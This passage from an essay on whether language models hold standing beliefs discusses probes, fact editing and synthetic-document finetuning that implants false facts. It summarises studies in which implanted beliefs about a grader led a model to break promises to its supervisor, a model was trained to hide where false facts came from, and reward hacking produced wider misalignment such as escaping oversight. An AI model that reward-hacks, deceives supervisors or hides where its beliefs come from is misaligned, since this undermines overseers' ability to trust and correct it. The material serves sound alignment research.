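Writing could also have helped by giving the model time to recall a complete answer. To check, a researcher can wait until the model writes "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", replace the name with "Michael Jackson", and let the model continue. If it then names Jackson's mother, Katherine Jackson, the answer depended on the written name. If it still names Wonder's mother, Lula Mae Hardaway, it had some other way to reach that answer. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations.

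### Storage and derivation in the four claims

For (A), the researcher would ask a model to complete both "The capital of France is" and "Paris is the capital of", without written reasoning. A strong model will surely complete both. Given the reversal experiments, it has probably stored a link in each direction, since the training text contains many sentences of both kinds. It could in theory work out the capital from the location of the French parliament. If it did, replacing the activations for the parliament should change its answer.

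Testing (B) takes more than one number, so the researcher could ask the model about all 900 three-digit numbers. If the model is right about nearly all of them, including numbers that rarely appear in lists of multiples, it must have a general method. It might also have stored the answer for 112. To find out, the researcher could look in the activations for something that varies with the remainder, such as a digit sum, and replace the value for 112 with the value for 111. If the answer for 112 changes to "divisible by 3", the model was using the general method. If the answer doesn't change, and the model gets most other numbers wrong, it has probably memorised a fact about 112.

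Storage is easier to rule out for (C). The researcher can replace 16,423 with thousands of randomly chosen numbers up to a billion. A model that answers correctly for all of them has not stored a sentence about each, so it must be comparing the number in the question with information it has about the planets. This shows how the model reaches the answer, but a dispositionalist could still say that it believed (C) all along.

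For (D), the result probably depends on the model. A model from 2023 might recall both facts but fail to combine them without writing out the steps. A current model might combine them in a single pass, or it might have stored the whole claim, because Stevie Wonder is famous enough for people to have written about his mother and his songs together. If replacing the singer in the activations changes the answer in 60 runs out of 100, the model probably uses both derivation and recall of the stored claim. A researcher could then say that the model partly derives the answer, but would have to ask about less famous singers to see what it does when it can't rely on a stored claim.

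## Testing whether a claim affects anything besides the answer to it

Suppose you ask an AI agent to plan a visit to the Eiffel Tower, and it books travel and a hotel in Paris. A forum post, *scattered thoughts on what it means for an llm to believe*, describes a discussion in which everyone agreed that such an agent believes the tower is in Paris. Nobody asked the agent where the tower was, so a question about its location cannot have produced the belief.

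A standing belief should affect plans, inferences and other answers before anyone raises the claim. A mere disposition to believe should not, because the belief does not exist yet. A researcher can test for this by giving the model a task whose right outcome depends on the claim but that does not mention it. As with Audi's argument about quick answers, success on the task is evidence of a belief only if the model's other beliefs would not have produced the same result.

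### Choosing a task

For (B), the researcher could ask 100 new instances how to set out 112 chairs in three equal rows, count how many object, and then repeat the test with 111 chairs. If 85 instances object to 112 and only 4 object to 111, the objections depend on whether the number is divisible by 3. If about 85 object to both, the model may object to requests like this whatever the number.

Even a clear difference doesn't show that the model held the belief beforehand, because the task may have prompted it to do the calculation. If an instance writes "112 divided by 3 leaves 1" while planning the rows, the task has had the same effect as a question. The researcher should therefore set t₀ just before the task. It also helps to make the task less suggestive, for example by putting the numbers of chairs and rows pages apart in a long conference brief. An instance that has to notice the problem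 before calculating is more likely to miss it.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because a model whose only goal is to follow instructions might write the seating plan even while representing that it won't work. It is therefore better to test the claim with several different tasks than with one.

Dispositionalists and interpretationists would usually credit a model with (B) if it objected in most such tasks, and not if it rarely did. Neither result is decisive for a representationalist who counts only stored claims, because a quick calculation could produce the objection, and a model that doesn't object may have stored the claim without accessing it, like the driver who heads for the closed bridge.

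(C) remains difficult because it is hard to think of a task that would depend on a separate belief about 16,423, not just on knowing that there are eight planets.

Asking the model afterwards what influenced its choice is a poor substitute for a comparison. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles and found that the models chose systematically but had limited ability to say what drove their choices.

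A statistical version of the test can detect information that a model uses without reporting it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, ask a model in one conversation how likely a patient is to have a disease, and in another what to do about the patient. Let p be the stated probability, a the chosen action, and θ whether the patient really has the disease, which the model is never told. If p includes everything the model knows about the disease, then

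Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease. If it then recommends treatment for half of those who have the disease and a tenth of those who don't, its choices must reflect information that the 30% estimate leaves out. Smolin and Wilder applied this check in their experiments and found that capable models' choices typically reflected little such information. As in the rest of their study, though, the models could have formed their view of each patient while reading the description.

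### Four criteria for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein approach use from the inside. They look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model relies on when it works out what to output. Such a state is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: what researchers read from the state is mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
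- *Coherence*: the readings are logically consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model tends to use the state as a belief when producing its output.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built a probe that was accurate but not very coherent. It correctly classified statements such as "Penguins can fly", but its data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained it on some other negated sentences. The probe had therefore not learned to detect truth in general.

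Meeting both of these criteria would still not be enough. Researchers can only train a probe on settled facts, which are also easy to look up and widely believed, so the probe could be detecting one of those properties instead. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent set of readings should not make "even" and "odd" both very likely. However, a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe could also pass this test, since those beliefs could be coherent too.

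The criterion of use helps exclude such alternatives. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher finds the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards "false". If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably using that state. This comes close to what a test of standing belief needs, because nobody has asked the model whether umbrellas keep people dry.

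Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria using linear probes. They probed the activations passed from layer to layer and individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and pushing activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. The direction for truth was consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse data. Results were especially encouraging for individual heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts.

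This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but the result for use needs careful interpretation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies the same criteria to emotions, points out that changing behaviour by altering a representation shows only a weak form of use, because it shows that the representation has effects but not that they are the effects an emotion should have. The same applies to belief, since pushing a state towards "false" might change an answer by making the model generally more hesitant.

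The criteria also leave open when the belief began. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set no condition on how a model's beliefs at different times should relate. A state that first arises when the model reads "112 is not divisible by 3" could therefore meet all four criteria. To find a standing belief, the researcher would have to look for the state during a task like the seating plan and alter it there.

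### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers ground them in how models behave across many situations. Their main worry is that researchers using a probe could mistake acceptance for belief. To accept a claim, in a sense they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and her questions and speeches will all be consistent with his innocence. Outside the trial, she might not act on that claim, for example by letting him look after her children.

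A state of acceptance might meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, since it could be coherent, appear across many subjects and guide what the model does. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell the two apart, they want researchers to vary a model's instructions, the wording of requests, the tools available and the earlier conversation, and see what the model does.

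They also worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. In the Othello experiments, for example, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers looked for black and white squares or for the current player's squares and the opponent's.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models because we have little of their behaviour to study but almost complete access to their internals, the reverse of our situation with people. They point out that a model makes no long-term plans and cannot collect its winnings from a bet. This argument is weaker now that agents write programs, send emails and search the web.

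A stronger reply is that developers can train a model to behave as if it believed something. Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) rewarded a model for treating a false fact as true and for never saying that the fact came from its instructions. This reward made their behavioural scores harder to trust, so they also examined the model's activations. Testing more conversations of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the training might have changed the model's behaviour in those too.

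Internal and behavioural methods work better together. Suppose a user tells a model to assume, for a quiz, that the capital of France is Lyon, and a probe classifies the claim as true. A researcher can keep running the probe while the user asks the model to book a real trip to the French parliament. If the probe then classifies the claim as false and the model books Paris, the model had only accepted the claim for the quiz without believing it. Friedman and Duede could welcome this combination, since they allow that internal methods are worth pursuing and deny only that these methods are the largest part of the account.

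### Editing a fact and following its consequences

Instead of looking for a belief that is already there, researchers can change a fact in a model and see what else changes. Causal tracing had pointed Meng and colleagues to a middle layer that mattered for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. To overwrite a fact, they treated part of such a layer as a kind of lookup table. Multiplying its weights W by a list of numbers k that stands for the tower gives a second list, which leads later layers to "Paris". They looked for a small change in the weights, ΔW, such that

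(W + ΔW)k = v′,

where v′ is a list that leads to "Rome", while disturbing the results for other subjects as little as possible.

If the edited model believes that the tower is in Rome, its answers should also place the tower in Italy. Early tests mostly checked the edited fact itself. In 2023, two benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, tested its consequences. MQuAKE used questions that combine several facts. Edited models often produced the new fact but failed questions about what followed from it.

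Editing a claim can leave a model's answers about the claim's consequences unchanged for several reasons. Suppose a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still gives its country as France. The model may have stored "The Eiffel Tower is in France" separately, which is likely given how often people write it. It may have missed the inference from Rome to Italy, as people miss inferences between beliefs they hold in separate fragments. Or the edit may work only for some wordings, so a question about the country still leads the model to Paris and then to France.

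Which wrong answer the model gives is evidence about why it failed. If it has only missed the inference, nothing in particular would lead it to say "France", and it might give no definite answer or name different countries on different occasions. If it says "France" every time, some of the old information is still affecting its answers. This consistency alone doesn't show whether the model stored the old consequence separately or still derives it from the old fact.

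### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model believe a false claim. The first was prompting. They had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method for editing weights. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. For each claim they used 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

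They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing it had learned contradicted them. Others were conceivable claims about earlier events, or technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

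The tests of generality are close to a test of standing belief. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. They left the baking temperature for cakes out of the safety question, but a model that believed the false fact should still give different advice.

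Prompting and synthetic documents both passed these tests for most facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it makes single-sentence changes and Slocum and colleagues had to split each detailed story into many such changes. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest.

Slocum and colleagues found that prompting a model with a false fact and training it on documents had different effects when they challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the false fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. When they tested Qwen3-32B as well, asking it to think for longer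 made little difference to what it had learned from documents.

Training failed mainly on claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But the model could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked it to find what was false. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between case. It also resembles a fragmented mind, which uses the new law for one task and the old law for another.

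Probe results were similar, but they depended on the probe. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the false facts as true, whether the facts came from prompts or documents. Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to pick out the false ones, testing them on topics left out of the probes' training. The probes identified most of the false facts. Among those implanted with documents, they missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe can separate the false facts from the others, this does not prove that the model disbelieves them, because synthetic documents may leave other traces, such as an unusual number of words that express surprise.

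A model may pass the tests of generality without having inferred the consequences itself. The stories behind the documents contained supporting details and possible implications. If some documents mentioned that bakers need thicker gloves at 450°F, the model may have stored that too. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was an important reason why the false facts generalized so widely. Varied documents could help a model infer more, or they could simply state more of the consequences. To find out which, a researcher would have to leave a consequence out of every document and then test for it.

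### Later tests of implanted facts

Testing an implanted fact also requires knowing what the model is trying to achieve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

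Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Late in the run, the copy that had read documents saying the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. Early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents may have changed the earlier version's beliefs less. But Højmark and colleagues think the later version's behavior depended more on what the grader rewards. If so, the earlier version could have held the belief even though it had little effect on this task. A researcher who used only that version might wrongly conclude that the documents had failed to implant the belief.

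Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a single model believe any fact they put inside a special tag in its instructions. Before training, Qwen3-8B sometimes acted on a false fact in the tag, but its answers nearly always mentioned where the fact came from, which looks more like acceptance than belief. They then trained it on documents about other false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag each time, and measured how often it acted on a new fact without mentioning the source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

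The new facts were still weaker than facts implanted by training directly on documents about them, especially when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. The trained model's internal activity looked more like belief than its answers did. Sutradhar and Roger used a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. These words appeared clearly when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model they appeared no more strongly for a false fact than for a true one. An instance of the trained model therefore seems to have something like a standing belief once the tag is in its context, although its weights contain no claim about that fact.

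A belief can also affect what someone learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tests this with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned in other ways, such as by trying to escape oversight. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider misalignment.

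Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking when asked, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it in debate. But after they trained it to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher than those of models not trained on the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). Stating the idea in the prompt during training, by contrast, had kept the score about as low as for models that never learned to cheat.

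So an implanted claim can pass most of the tests that Slocum and colleagues used and still not affect later learning as one would expect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, in this case the one between cheating and bad behaviour generally. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat took on those views. For a dispositionalist, the failure to affect later learning means that one part of the pattern of dispositions is missing. But it may not show that the belief was absent, because people can sincerely believe that a habit is harmless and still change for the worse as they practise it.

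### Changing the singer of "Superstition"

Editing can help with (D), which depends on who sang "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother was. Suppose a researcher trains a copy of a model on documents in which Michael Jackson sang the song. The documents never mention anyone's mother, so if the answer to (D) changes, the model cannot have learned the new answer from a sentence that states it. After training, 96 of 100 new instances name Jackson as the singer.

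The researcher then asks other instances for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Separately, the researcher asks for a plan of a small exhibition, without mentioning mothers. The brief lists six songs, including "Superstition" but no others by Wonder and none by Jackson. It also lists photographs of several women, including Lula Mae Hardaway and Katherine Jackson, and asks for a layout that will make sense to visitors. The original model must do the same tasks for comparison. If it never put Hardaway's photograph beside the song, her absence from the edited model's plan would not be evidence that the edit had an effect.

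| Answer to the question about the mother | Photograph beside "Superstition" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Katherine Jackson | Katherine Jackson | The model combines the new fact with what it knows about Jackson, even when nobody asks about mothers |
| Katherine Jackson | Lula Mae Hardaway | The question leads the model to combine the facts, but the plan still relies on older information |
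| Lula Mae Hardaway | Lula Mae Hardaway | The model stored the old claim separately, or the new fact does not reach these tasks |
| Varies | Varies | The model often fails to combine the two facts |

If the model still answers "Hardaway", the researcher can help explain why by training the copy again, this time on documents that say Stevie Wonder's mother is an invented woman, Ruth Ellison. If the model now names Ellison as the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it is still using Wonder to work out the answer, and the first edit did not affect this question. If it still says "Hardaway", although it names Jackson as the singer and Ellison as Wonder's mother in many wordings, it has probably stored a direct link from the song to Hardaway.

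Suppose instead that the original model puts Hardaway's photograph beside the song in 70 plans out of 100, and the edited model puts Katherine Jackson's there in 66. Since changing the singer changed the photograph in so many plans, the original model was probably also deriving the connection from the singer. A representationalist who counts only stored claims would say that its instances formed the belief while planning the exhibition. A dispositionalist could say that they believed (D) before they read the brief, especially if the claim also affected other tasks, such as a quiz about musical families or a draft of Wonder's biography.
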